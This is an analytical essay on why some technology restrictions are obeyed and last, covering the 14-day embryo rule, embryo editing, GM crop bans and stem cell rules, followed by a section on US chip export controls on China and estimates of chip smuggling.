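Scientists who wanted to grow embryos for longer asked for a change in the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed growing embryos past 14 days from the prohibited activities in its guidelines. It set no new limit but called for public engagement to inform any change in regulation, according to the law firm Bristows. The guidelines can't override a statute, so the 14-day limit still applied to British scientists. But in countries where the rule was only guidance, the society no longer opposed longer experiments outright.

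Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), also proposed a longer limit, of 28 days, in 2024, according to the Progress Educational Trust's news service, BioNews. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed 30 days, after a review that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Under the council's proposal, scientists would have to justify a specific limit for each project that went past 14 days, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of their licence.

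Parliament has not acted on either proposal, so the 1990 limit still applies. The United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands also keep to 14 days, according to BBC Science Focus. If Britain alone extended its limit to 30 days, scientists elsewhere would have a reason to move their embryo research to Britain.

Warnock tied the limit to a change in the embryo, whereas the proposed new limits are based on what scientists need. A 30-day limit would let scientists watch the first organs begin to form and see the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Greely suggests a limit based on the first four or five weeks, when miscarried or aborted embryos are very hard to obtain for research. Under Greely's limit, scientists would once again give up little by obeying, at least until they found a reason to want older embryos in the laboratory.

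Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that it hardly restricted anyone until longer experiments began to look feasible, and that scientists then called for an extension. She adds that the promised benefits are speculative and that the people promising them stand to gain most directly. Norah Fogarty, a scientist at King's College London, replies in effect that the public wants research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, which requires studying the stages at which they arise. The timing of the calls also has an innocent explanation, since there was little reason to argue over experiments that nobody could do. Still, people who supported the rule before 2016 were supporting a limit that didn't stop scientists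 from doing anything they could otherwise have done.

### Embryo models

Scientists can also avoid the rule by studying something that may not legally be an embryo. Under the right conditions, human stem cells assemble into structures that resemble an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. Many laws define an embryo by how it was created, or limit research by counting days from fertilisation, so it is unclear whether they cover these models. Britain's 1990 Act had a similar gap for cloned embryos until 2001. Warnock's day count also does not work for the models, because they have no day of fertilisation and can start at a stage that an ordinary embryo takes days to reach.

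In 2023 scientists in Israel, and then in Britain, grew embryo models to roughly the stage of a 14-day embryo. "They could have taken them further," the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told BBC Science Focus, but they stopped because the legal and ethical position was so uncertain. The 14-day rule may not have applied to these models, and the scientists may have followed it partly out of self-interest, since a scandal could have prompted a strict law.

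Britain's existing regulations don't cover research on embryo models, though two organisations published a voluntary code for it in 2024. In Australia, a legal interpretation that treats the models as embryos has effectively halted the research, according to the Nuffield Council. The council wants British law to state that the models are not embryos but to ban implanting them in a person or an animal.

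If the models improve, they could substitute for older embryos and reduce the pressure to extend the 14-day rule, much as iPS cells reduced the pressure on Germany's cut-off date. But scientists will need real embryos of the same age to check the models' accuracy, and the more closely the models resemble embryos, the harder it will be to justify treating the two differently.

### He Jiankui

Scientists in China reported the first editing of human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) reports that the backlash was immediate and that a third child from an embryo he edited was born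 later. There is no proof that the children are protected from HIV, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

Chinese investigators concluded that the scientist had forged his ethics approval and that some of the doctors involved did not know the embryos were edited. Ethics review depends on researchers submitting their real plans, so it offered little protection against someone who set out to deceive. The authorities acted only after the project had become public, partly through his own announcement. Someone who wanted a healthy child and no fame would be harder to catch, and the same is true of cloning.

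China's ministry guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The government then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the worst. A new civil code also requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect ethics. No further births of edited children have come to light anywhere.

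### Companies that want to edit embryos

In the United States, the Aderholt Amendment, a clause of about 100 words, is the barrier to gene-edited babies. Congress has attached it to the yearly spending bill for about a decade, and does the same with Dickey-Wicker. The clause stops the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which effectively makes doing so illegal. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that one start-up said openly that it was campaigning to revise the clause.

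Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent years editing embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to use the technique in clinics until several companies appeared in 2025.

| Company | Where it might work | What it has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive, San Francisco | Possibly the United Arab Emirates, according to the *Wall Street Journal* | Raised about $30 million; says it will establish safety before any birth |
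| Bootstrap Bio, California | Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, for trials in adults | Sought investors; promotes genes for height and intelligence |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | United States, where it wanted the law revised | Closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders |
| Origin Genomics, its successor | United States only | Says it will follow federal and state rules |

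Preventive has the most money. The Independent reported that its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; his husband, Oliver Mulherin; and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Katherine Long, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who investigated the company, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that its executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate.

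Long described embryo editing as legal in the Emirates, but Wits University notes that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing. Both can be true, because a country may have no rule against it. Bootstrap Bio's interest in Honduras is weaker evidence of jurisdiction shopping than it appears, since the trials its co-founder discussed were on adults. The companies have discussed moving abroad, but none is known to have started a pregnancy there.

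They may also have few patients. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, so embryo testing is a strong substitute for editing. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that found fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle. If a dozen families each paid $5,000, the American market would be worth $60,000 a year, a very small return on $30 million.

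Other countries have more such couples, including possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa at risk of passing on sickle cell disease. But a large business would probably have to serve couples who could already choose a healthy embryo, or parents who want taller or cleverer children. Preventive says it is interested only in preventing disease, but Max Berry, co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing against disease had no real benefit and that the technique was only for enhancement.

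Berry also thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, estimated in June 2025 that the technology would be ready in three to five years. Three societies representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

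One reason for their caution is that CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or edits them differently. A technician can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful error and the technician tests five at random, the test has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing the error. Newer tools that change DNA without cutting both strands make fewer errors, but they don't remove the need to check every cell.

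In May 2025 the three societies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes stronger national laws, no funding or academic credit for people who go ahead, and limits on their access to equipment and materials. BioNews noted that the call has no legal force. A moratorium would be weaker than the open-ended bans many countries already have, but it would cover countries with no ban. In November, after the news about the start-ups, the societies repeated the call and asked governments to prevent medical tourism, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The societies' members develop treatments for people who are already born, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding a scandal over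 edited babies.

Some of the restrictions they want already exist in private contracts. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the newer editing tools, told Undark that its written licences forbid using them to make changes to human DNA that children would inherit. A company that depends on those licences could lose them for breaking this term, wherever it worked. But a patent is enforceable only in countries that have granted it, so the term wouldn't necessarily stop someone willing to work without a licence.

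Governments have not loosened their rules on heritable editing. South Africa came closest when its research ethics council included a section on it in its 2024 guidelines. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. South African lawyers still disagree about whether the ban on reproductive cloning also covers editing. In October 2026 two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for international standards with credible oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

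### Why scientists kept one limit and broke the other

Criminal penalties don't fully explain why scientists obeyed the 14-day rule. The American team of 2016 faced no federal penalty and still stopped within the limit. The rewards for breaking the rule and for editing a baby differed more than the penalties did. A scientist who kept an embryo for a fifteenth day would have gained some data but lost their reputation, while the first person to edit a baby could at least hope for a place in history. Scientists who wanted longer experiments also had a reason to wait, because they had a realistic chance of changing the rule.

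A single violation of the bar on gene-edited babies can also do more harm than a single violation of the 14-day rule. A laboratory that keeps an embryo for 15 days can destroy it the next day, but an edited child will live with the changes and may pass them on. If 99 laboratories in 100 obeyed each rule, the 14-day limit would be working well, but the bar on edited babies would already have failed at its main purpose.

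China responded to He Jiankui by enforcing its rules and then tightening its law. Scientists have almost always complied with the 14-day rule, but support for it has steadily fallen among the people who supervise it. Within ten years of the first experiments to approach the limit, the British regulator that enforces the rule had asked Parliament to change it, and if Parliament agrees, the rule will have eroded without anyone breaking it.

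Adopting the 14-day rule early may have helped it last, though nobody could have predicted from decades of easy compliance that researchers would later want more time. Scientists had little to lose in 1990, so few had reason to fight the rule, and by 2016 anyone who wanted to extend it had to persuade Parliament to change a settled law. A government that tried to impose the same limit today would face organised opposition from researchers who had already planned experiments.

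A careful company does not yet give up much by obeying the ban on embryo editing, because even Preventive says the method is not ready. If the method becomes safe enough to meet Preventive's own standard while Congress keeps the Aderholt Amendment, the company will have to choose between waiting and moving abroad.

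## Which features went with compliance

In these nine cases, only Brazilian soybean growers and Indian cotton growers broke the rules in large numbers. One scientist is known to have broken the rule against creating gene-edited babies. Everyone else seems to have mostly obeyed, although for years nobody could have broken the cloning ban or the 14-day rule.

Unlike the people who complied, the growers could earn much more by breaking the rule than by following it, and few of their neighbours disapproved. To find out which of these differences mattered, we need cases in which only one was present.

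### The nine cases side by side

In the table, *gain* means how much better a violator could expect to do than under the best legal option, before any penalty. *Visibility* is how easily an outsider could detect a violation, and *helpers* are the other people a violator needs. *Sanctions* come from buyers or professional peers, and *trade pressure* comes from other countries that want the restriction lifted. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

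| Case | Durability | Compliance | Moved abroad | Gain | Copying | Visibility | Helpers | Sanctions | Substitute | Moral agreement | Legal form | Trade pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, GM soybeans | Ended 2005 | Low in the south | No | High | Easy | Medium | Few | Weak in the south | Poor | Low | Court order | Strong |
| India, herbicide-tolerant cotton | In force | Low | No | High | Medium | Medium | Few | Weak | Poor | Low | Approval withheld | Weak |
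| EU, GM planting | In force, narrows in 2028 | High | Some | Low | Hard | Medium | Few | Strong | Good | Medium | Approval withheld, national bans | Weak (strong on imports) |
| Mexico, GM maize planting | In force | High, with accidents | Unclear | Medium | Medium | Medium | Few | Weak | Good | Medium | Court order, then constitution | Weak (strong on imports) |
| US, stem cell funding (2001) | Ended 2009 | High | Some | Medium | Easy | High | Several | Strong | Partial | Low | Funding limit | None |
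| Germany, stem cells | In force, date moved in 2008 | High | Some | Low | Easy | High | Several | Strong | Partial | Medium | Criminal law | None |
| Reproductive cloning | In force | No known breach | Attempts | Low | Hard | Low | Dozens | Strong | Good | High | Criminal law in some countries | None |
| 14-day rule | In force | High | None known | Low | Medium | Medium | Several | Strong | Partial | Medium, falling | Criminal law or guidance | None |
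| Gene-edited babies | In force, tightened | One known breach | Discussed | Medium | Medium | Low | Several | Strong | Good | High | Varies; criminal in China since 2021 | None |

How well people complied with a restriction had little to do with how long it lasted. American scientists obeyed the limit on funding for embryonic stem cell research, but it ended after less than eight years. India's restriction is still in force, although about a quarter of the country's cotton is illegal.

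Work moved abroad mainly where people still wanted to do it but obeyed the rule at home. Brazilian and Indian growers had no reason to leave, because they could plant GM crops illegally on their own land. But this pattern may only reflect who is able to move, since biologists can change jobs and companies can move their laboratories, while growers can't take their land with them.

### Private gain and legal substitutes

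Low private gain went with compliance more closely than most of the other features did. Private gain was high in the two cases of mass violation and low in four of the cases where people obeyed. *Opposition to transgenic technologies* supports this pattern. It describes farmers smuggling, saving and breeding illegal seed, and notes that insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, two traits that cut farmers' costs, still dominate the world's GM acreage.

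Mexico fits the pattern worst. Large-scale farmers in the north wanted GM maize, and seed companies applied to sell it there in 2012, yet no large illegal crop has been found since a judge suspended the permits. The difficulty of copying the seed could explain this just as well, since commercial maize is usually hybrid and growers need new seed each year.

A good substitute also goes with compliance, but it isn't really a separate feature. If the banned activity is worth *V* to someone, the best legal alternative is worth *S*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the loss on being caught is *L*, breaking the rule pays when

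*V* − *S* > *p* × *L*

The left-hand side is the private gain, which a better substitute lowers by raising *S*. An Indian grower who would otherwise weed by hand gains at least ₹9,350 an acre from illegal cotton, based on the seed industry's figures for weeding. If a legal method of weeding cost ₹3,000 an acre (an invented figure), the gain would fall to about ₹350 without any extra government inspectors.

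Substitutes can't fully explain compliance, because German scientists obeyed the 2002 law for more than five years before anyone made human iPS cells. A substitute also has to provide what the violator wants. Embryo testing could not have made He Jiankui famous, even though it can give most couples a healthy child.

When the gain is small, it takes little to deter people. Romania never opted out of GM maize, so its farmers could plant it legally, but they stopped in 2015. A 2025 US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report on Romania attributes this mainly to the rules on keeping GM maize separate, certifying it and tracing it.

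### The same soybean in Romania

Ease of copying seems to explain why Brazil's ban on GM soybeans eroded and why bans on human cloning lasted, but it doesn't fit the stem cell restrictions. Brazilian farmers could grow many sacks of seed from one smuggled sack, and ease of copying is central to the argument of Herring's *Stealth seeds* (2007). Human cloning is hard to copy, and nobody is known to have done it. Laboratories can multiply stem cell lines as easily as farmers can multiply soybeans, but there is no sign that American or German scientists did so illegally.

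Romania is a closer comparison, because its farmers grew the same Roundup Ready soybean as Brazil's and stopped when the country joined the EU in 2007. They had both the means and a financial reason to continue. All About Feed's *Romania harvests trouble with GM crops* reports that they had planted much of the 2006 crop with untraceable, uncertified seed, and that some did not know it was GM. In FoodNavigator's *Romanian GM ban slammed by biotech industry* (2006), a spokesman for the industry group EuropaBio said the crop had raised farmers' incomes.

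Romanian farmers planted about 190,000 hectares of soybeans in 2006, about 70% of them GM, and the total then fell to around 65,000, according to USDA's *Romania Reaffirms Role of Scientific Opinion* (2013). The conventional crop in 2006 therefore covered about 57,000 hectares, so the later total is close to what would remain if nearly all the GM soybeans had disappeared. But the GM area may have been smaller. *Genetically Modified Crops in Romania before and after the Accession* (Antofie and Sand-Sava, 2022) puts it at 87,500 hectares before 2007, in which case many conventional growers must have stopped planting soybeans too.

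The Black Sea's *Scale of illegal GM cultivation in Romania lacks scrutiny* questions whether compliance was so complete. Average soybean yields rose from 1,820 kilograms a hectare in 2006 to 2,135 in 2011, although farmers say that GM soybeans yield twice as much as conventional ones. If the farmers were right, and yields of each type hadn't changed, nearly the whole 2011 crop would have been GM. More likely, the farmers exaggerated or something else changed, such as the weather or which farms still grew soybeans. The fall in the soybean area still suggests that most farmers complied, though some illegal planting may have continued.

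Romanian farmers had more to lose than Brazilian ones. An agricultural consultant warned in 2006 that without EU-style tracing and labelling, Romanian products containing soybeans would lose access to EU markets. GMWatch's *Romania harvests trouble with its gm crops* (2006) adds that EU money for farm projects was also at risk. Brazil worried mainly about China, which would buy GM soybeans as long as Brazil had approved them. GM seed was easy to copy, so mass violation was possible in both countries, but in Romania the EU could threaten the income of farmers and the government.

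### Detection and accomplices

The visibility of violations doesn't explain why European growers complied with GM crop rules and Indian growers didn't, unless visibility includes whether anyone checks. A GM plant is no easier to spot in Spain than in India, and a test can identify it in either country. The American and German stem cell rules fit the explanation better, because grant records, licences and published papers show which lines a laboratory uses. Cloning fits it worst, since a cloned child would look like any other, yet nobody is known to have produced one. We could have missed a case, however, because it would be so hard to see.

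*Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, suggests that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure. These nine cases can't test that idea, because people do the restricted work on ordinary farms and in ordinary laboratories and fertility clinics. Nuclear technology would be a better test. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) uses it as the model for international control of a risky technology that takes substantial resources and has physical assets governments can monitor.

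Human cloning requires more helpers than the other activities. A would-be cloner has to recruit egg donors, surrogate mothers and skilled technicians, any of whom might refuse or talk. But European maize growers and Indian cotton growers need equally few helpers, so the number of helpers doesn't explain why the maize growers obey and the cotton growers don't. Violators can also deceive their helpers, as He Jiankui deceived some of his doctors.

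Whether one of the helpers is easy to find and has something to lose may matter more than how many helpers there are. Brazilian soybean mills could collect Monsanto's royalties because every load passed through them. *Taking Monsanto to court* argues that private systems of this kind gave the company much the same control in Brazil and India as it had in the United States, despite different patent laws. Sandberg describes a similar approach to online gambling, a 2006 American law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around it, but it kept the American market from growing.

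### Buyers and professional peers

Strong sanctions from buyers or peers went with compliance in the EU and in most of the scientific cases. The case of the gene-edited babies fits this pattern worst, because the researcher broke the rule despite an obvious risk to his career. Mexican growers are another exception, because they complied with little sign of such sanctions.

Recreational drugs help separate the effect of professional sanctions from that of the law itself, because the same substances were illegal for scientists as for dealers and users. Sandberg notes that decades of drug laws left use widespread but drastically reduced scientific research on those drugs. He explains that researchers usually work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law, and want funding and prestige, while a drug dealer is already a criminal.

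Even here, differences in what people gain could also explain compliance. A drug user benefits in private, but a scientist gains little from an experiment that nobody can publish. Professional sanctions may work mainly by removing the reward for forbidden work. He Jiankui was an exception because he could still hope for fame.

### Private gain or moral agreement

Broad moral agreement and low private gain usually occur together, so either could explain most of the cases in the table. In Brazil and India, growers had a lot to gain and few people thought they were doing wrong. Cloning offers little private gain, and almost everyone disapproves of it. People complied in the EU, in Germany and under the 14-day rule, where the gain is low and agreement is moderate, which is consistent with either explanation.

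The American limit on funding embryonic stem cell research is one case that can separate moral agreement from gain as explanations for compliance. Moral agreement was about as weak as in Brazil, since majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to overturn the policy, yet scientists complied. They had less to gain from breaking the rule than Brazil's growers did, because they could legally do the same research with private money. Gain therefore explains this case better than moral agreement does, but so does dependence on the government, since a university that misspent a federal grant could lose others.

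People condemn human cloning and gene editing about equally, but only editing has a known violator. Editing offered a plausible route to fame and perhaps to a market, whereas after Clonaid's false claims, anyone who announced a clone could expect mostly ridicule. This again favours gain as the explanation, but in 2018 editing was also far easier than cloning, whatever a scientist's ambition or scruples.

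None of the nine cases combines high gain with broad moral agreement, so the table can't show whether moral agreement would withstand strong temptation. The closest example is biological weapons. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* lists them among the technologies with the strongest treaties and taboos, but notes that the Soviet Union signed the treaties and kept developing the weapons. Most other governments may have had little temptation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, which made restraint easier.

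Moral disapproval and the gain from breaking a ban also affect each other. Shoppers' dislike of GM food lowers what European growers can earn from it, so moral disapproval can work by reducing gain. The prospect of gain can also weaken disapproval. Scientists broadly supported the 14-day rule while obeying it required no sacrifice, and many turned against it once longer experiments looked possible. Some of the moral agreement behind other untested bans may be just as dependent on having nothing to give up. The agreement on cloning would be tested if people began to want cloned bodies for organs.

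### Legal form and trade pressure

Legal form predicts compliance poorly. India and the EU both withhold approval, with opposite results. Scientists kept to the 14-day limit on embryo research both in Britain, where exceeding it is a crime, and in the United States, where only professional guidance applied. In Brazil, the threat of one to three years in prison did not stop farmers from growing GM soybeans. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists neutron bombs among weapons that states have mutually held back from even without a formal treaty.

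Funding limits are different because people can legally avoid them, as American stem cell scientists did by using private and state money. Maastricht University (2019) describes the same pattern in cloud seeding, which the US government defunded after a public outcry over its use in the Vietnam War. By 2000 the country was spending barely a million dollars a year on it, but preliminary research by Zahar Koretsky found that the federal cuts had little effect on small-scale seeding against drought.

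Trade pressure affects how long a restriction lasts more than whether people obey it. Brazil is the clearest example, because China's demand for an official approval helped end its ban. The EU's planting restrictions are the main counterexample, since they survived years of American opposition. Odobescu (2013), in *Romania bowing to US pressure to rethink GMO ban*, reported that Romanian legislators were changing their minds after heavy American lobbying. Farmers there still can't legally grow GM soybeans. Domestic losses explain much of the same pattern. Enforcing Brazil's ban would have meant burning a billion dollars' worth of soybeans, whereas Europe's planting bans cost its own farmers little.

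### How restrictions eroded

Widespread illegal planting led to legalisation in Brazil and perhaps contributed to it for India's first GM cotton, but it has not led India to legalise herbicide-tolerant cotton. Once farmers can plant illegally without much risk, the government may face less pressure to change the law, unless a buyer or lender needs the crop to be legal.

Legislators can also narrow what a rule covers, as the EU will do for gene-edited plants in 2028. Narrowing a rule meets less resistance than repealing it because its supporters can keep the part they care about most. Sometimes scientists develop something the existing definition doesn't cover, as happened with embryo models in Britain, and the rule narrows without any new law.

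A change of government can be enough to reverse a policy that one official controls. Obama revoked Bush's limit on stem cell funding by executive order, and the American rules on fetal tissue have changed with each president since 2019. When repeal requires a vote in parliament, a new government usually has to persuade people outside the executive.

Replacement funding weakens a restriction without changing its text. With California's $3 billion, some American laboratories needed the repeal much less by 2009. Such funding can also help the rule last, because the most influential institutions are often the first to find other money.

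The last route is to move a deadline. Germany moved its cut-off date in 2008, and British bodies have proposed extending the 14-day limit to 28 or 30 days. Opponents in Germany warned that one move would lead to more, but parliament has not moved the date again in the 18 years since. This is weak evidence against the warning, because it is only one example and because iPS cells, which arrived just before the change, reduced demand for another.

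Redefinition, a change of government, replacement funding or a moved deadline can weaken a restriction without anyone breaking the law. This is one reason good compliance is such a weak predictor of how long a rule will last.

### What helped restrictions last

Several restrictions have lasted because changing them takes more effort than keeping them. Congress uses large spending bills to renew its bans on funding embryo destruction and on considering edited embryos. Mexico's planting ban is now in the constitution. India's regulator can keep the restriction on cotton in place by not reaching a decision.

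Officials also have personal reasons to leave things as they are. AI Impacts argues that regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. Its examples are nuclear power and medical trials, but the argument fits GM crops too. An Indian minister could lose office for approving a cotton that harms people, but can delay approval and leave farmers to find the seed themselves.

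Exceptions often reduce opposition to the rest of a ban. European livestock farmers can import GM feed, German biologists can import old embryonic stem cell lines, and American scientists could use private money. Each exception made the restriction less effective, but it also satisfied people who might otherwise have fought for repeal.

Restrictions were also easier to introduce when nobody yet earned a living from what they prohibited. Sandberg observes that technologies that no strong interest group opposes tend to develop until they are hard to stop, and that the people affected rarely notice them early enough to have much influence. The 14-day rule and the cloning bans are exceptions. Louise Brown and Dolly made front-page news, so governments acted before anyone had a business to defend.

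### Earlier surveys

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, compiled the largest collection of cases. He described it as containing about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, with a subjective rating of how strong the restraint was, and cautioned that many need much more investigation. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which ended without a bomb.

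In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists three things that seem to have helped a single country or institution hold back from a technology on its own: a long development path with uncertain rewards and nothing to sell along the way, control of the work by one institution, and public aversion. Human cloning had the long, uncertain path and the public aversion. The Roundup Ready soybean casts some doubt on the value of control by one institution, since Monsanto developed it alone and lost control of it as soon as farmers had the seed. Such control probably helps only while the technology is still difficult to copy.

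A collection this large could help separate the effects of features that occur together in a small one, but only if the cause of each case is clear. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which people saw as more masculine and better suited to touring. Poor batteries would also have made electric cars unsuitable for touring, and if that is why they declined, the case isn't one of restraint.

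The AI Impacts project uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A European farmer who doesn't plant an unprofitable GM maize would not count. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM organisms and genetic engineering of humans as plausible cases that the project has not investigated.

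Based on its studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, AI Impacts emphasises social norms, especially those backed by enforceable regulations, and the influence of scientists while a field is young. Its own evidence shows that such norms can break down quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The stem cell society's decision in 2021 to stop prohibiting embryo research beyond 14 days could have a similar effect, but criminal law still prevents such research in Britain.

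*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. The contrast between cloning and GM seed supports this, though researchers followed the rules on using stem cell lines, which shows that spread isn't inevitable. The essay also counts the absence of cloned soldiers as a successful restraint, but this is weak evidence because nobody has shown that an army both wanted them and could have made them.

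In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope are sceptical of legal bans on research because they think law is too imprecise for fast-moving science, hard to enforce across borders, slow to change and open to improper influence, and because nobody can reliably predict a ban's effects. They prefer professional norms, codes of conduct, limits on publication and moratoriums that scientists start themselves. Britain's 1990 law supports their point about imprecision, since a court ruled in 2001 that it did not cover cloned embryos and higher courts later ruled that it did. But the slowness of legal change also helped the 14-day rule survive after scientists turned against it. Professional norms were enough to stop the American embryo team in 2016 but not He Jiankui.

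### What nine cases can establish

Nine cases are too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose nine features had nothing to do with compliance and each singled out two cases at random. There are 36 ways to choose two cases from nine, so each feature would have a 1 in 36 chance of singling out Brazil and India. The chance that at least one of the nine would do so is 1 − (35/36)⁹, or about 22%. High private gain and a poor substitute both single out those two cases, but they count as one match because the second is part of the first.

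The two failures also share features that the table leaves out. Both involve farmers in countries where the state had trouble enforcing the rule in the countryside, whereas all the scientific cases involve people with licences, grants or reputations to protect. The apparent effect of gain could therefore come mainly from other differences between farmers and scientists. Romania's farmers obeyed, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but Romania is one country and joined the EU at the same time.

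These cases are also famous, and people remember bans that failed spectacularly or prohibited something frightening. A dull restriction that everyone obeyed, or that officials quietly dropped, is less likely to be included. This selection may therefore exaggerate how sharply bans divide into successes and failures.

The scores can be circular, because some are partly inferred from whether people complied. Sandberg says that the cloning ban succeeded simply because demand was very low, but much of the evidence for low demand is that few people have tried to buy a clone. Similarly, it is easy to say that a researcher expected fame from editing babies once he has done it. Evidence from before a ban avoids this problem. French farmers quadrupled their GM maize area in the year before their government prohibited it, so we know they wanted the crop. Nobody had legally cloned a person or edited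 a baby before the bans, so we have no similar evidence of demand for either.

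## Restrictions on frontier AI so far and how they are avoided

Frontier AI, unlike human cloning, has many paying customers, so restrictions on it face commercial pressure from the start. As of early December 2026, no country is known to forbid companies from training a frontier model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats a ban on large training runs as an option that governments may one day want but could lose. For now, governments restrict who can get AI chips and what some AI systems may do, and American towns vote on where companies may build data centres.

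### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models. Barnett says training one such model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The rules make the chips harder to get, but they don't forbid Chinese companies from training models.

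Each early rule defined the restricted chips by their technical specifications. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, could therefore make a new chip that fell just outside the definition, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes.

| Date | Change in the American rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips by computing speed and by the speed of their links to other chips | Nvidia sold China about 240,000 chips with slower links |
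| October 2023 | Restricted those chips too | Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a much slower chip with a lot of memory |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips by July |
| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction | China restricted H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case approval of chips such as the faster H200 | Large orders stayed unconfirmed for some time |
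| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

The redesigned chips were legal, and ChinaTalk considers the first ones barely worse than the originals. The later H20 had only about 15% of the H200's computing speed, which made it poor for training, but its memory arguably made it better than the older H100 at running finished models. The rule therefore restricted training models much more than running them.

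The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. Before January 2026, officials refused by default to license exports of H200 chips to China. They now consider each application individually, with conditions that include independent testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

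The Biden administration's broadest rule had almost no effect. The rule, announced in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of the trained parameters, or weights, of some AI models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

### How many chips smugglers moved

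*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so nearly all advanced chips went where American law allowed. But it is also about a third of the computing power inside China, so smuggling may have added 50% to what Chinese companies could buy legally or make at home.

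Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left the legal supply chain. It then subtracts for allegations that may be false and adds for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

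The first method depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators have found. For example, if 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China (an invented figure), the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are all within one another's margins of error, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. ChinaTalk also raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion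 worth of chips.

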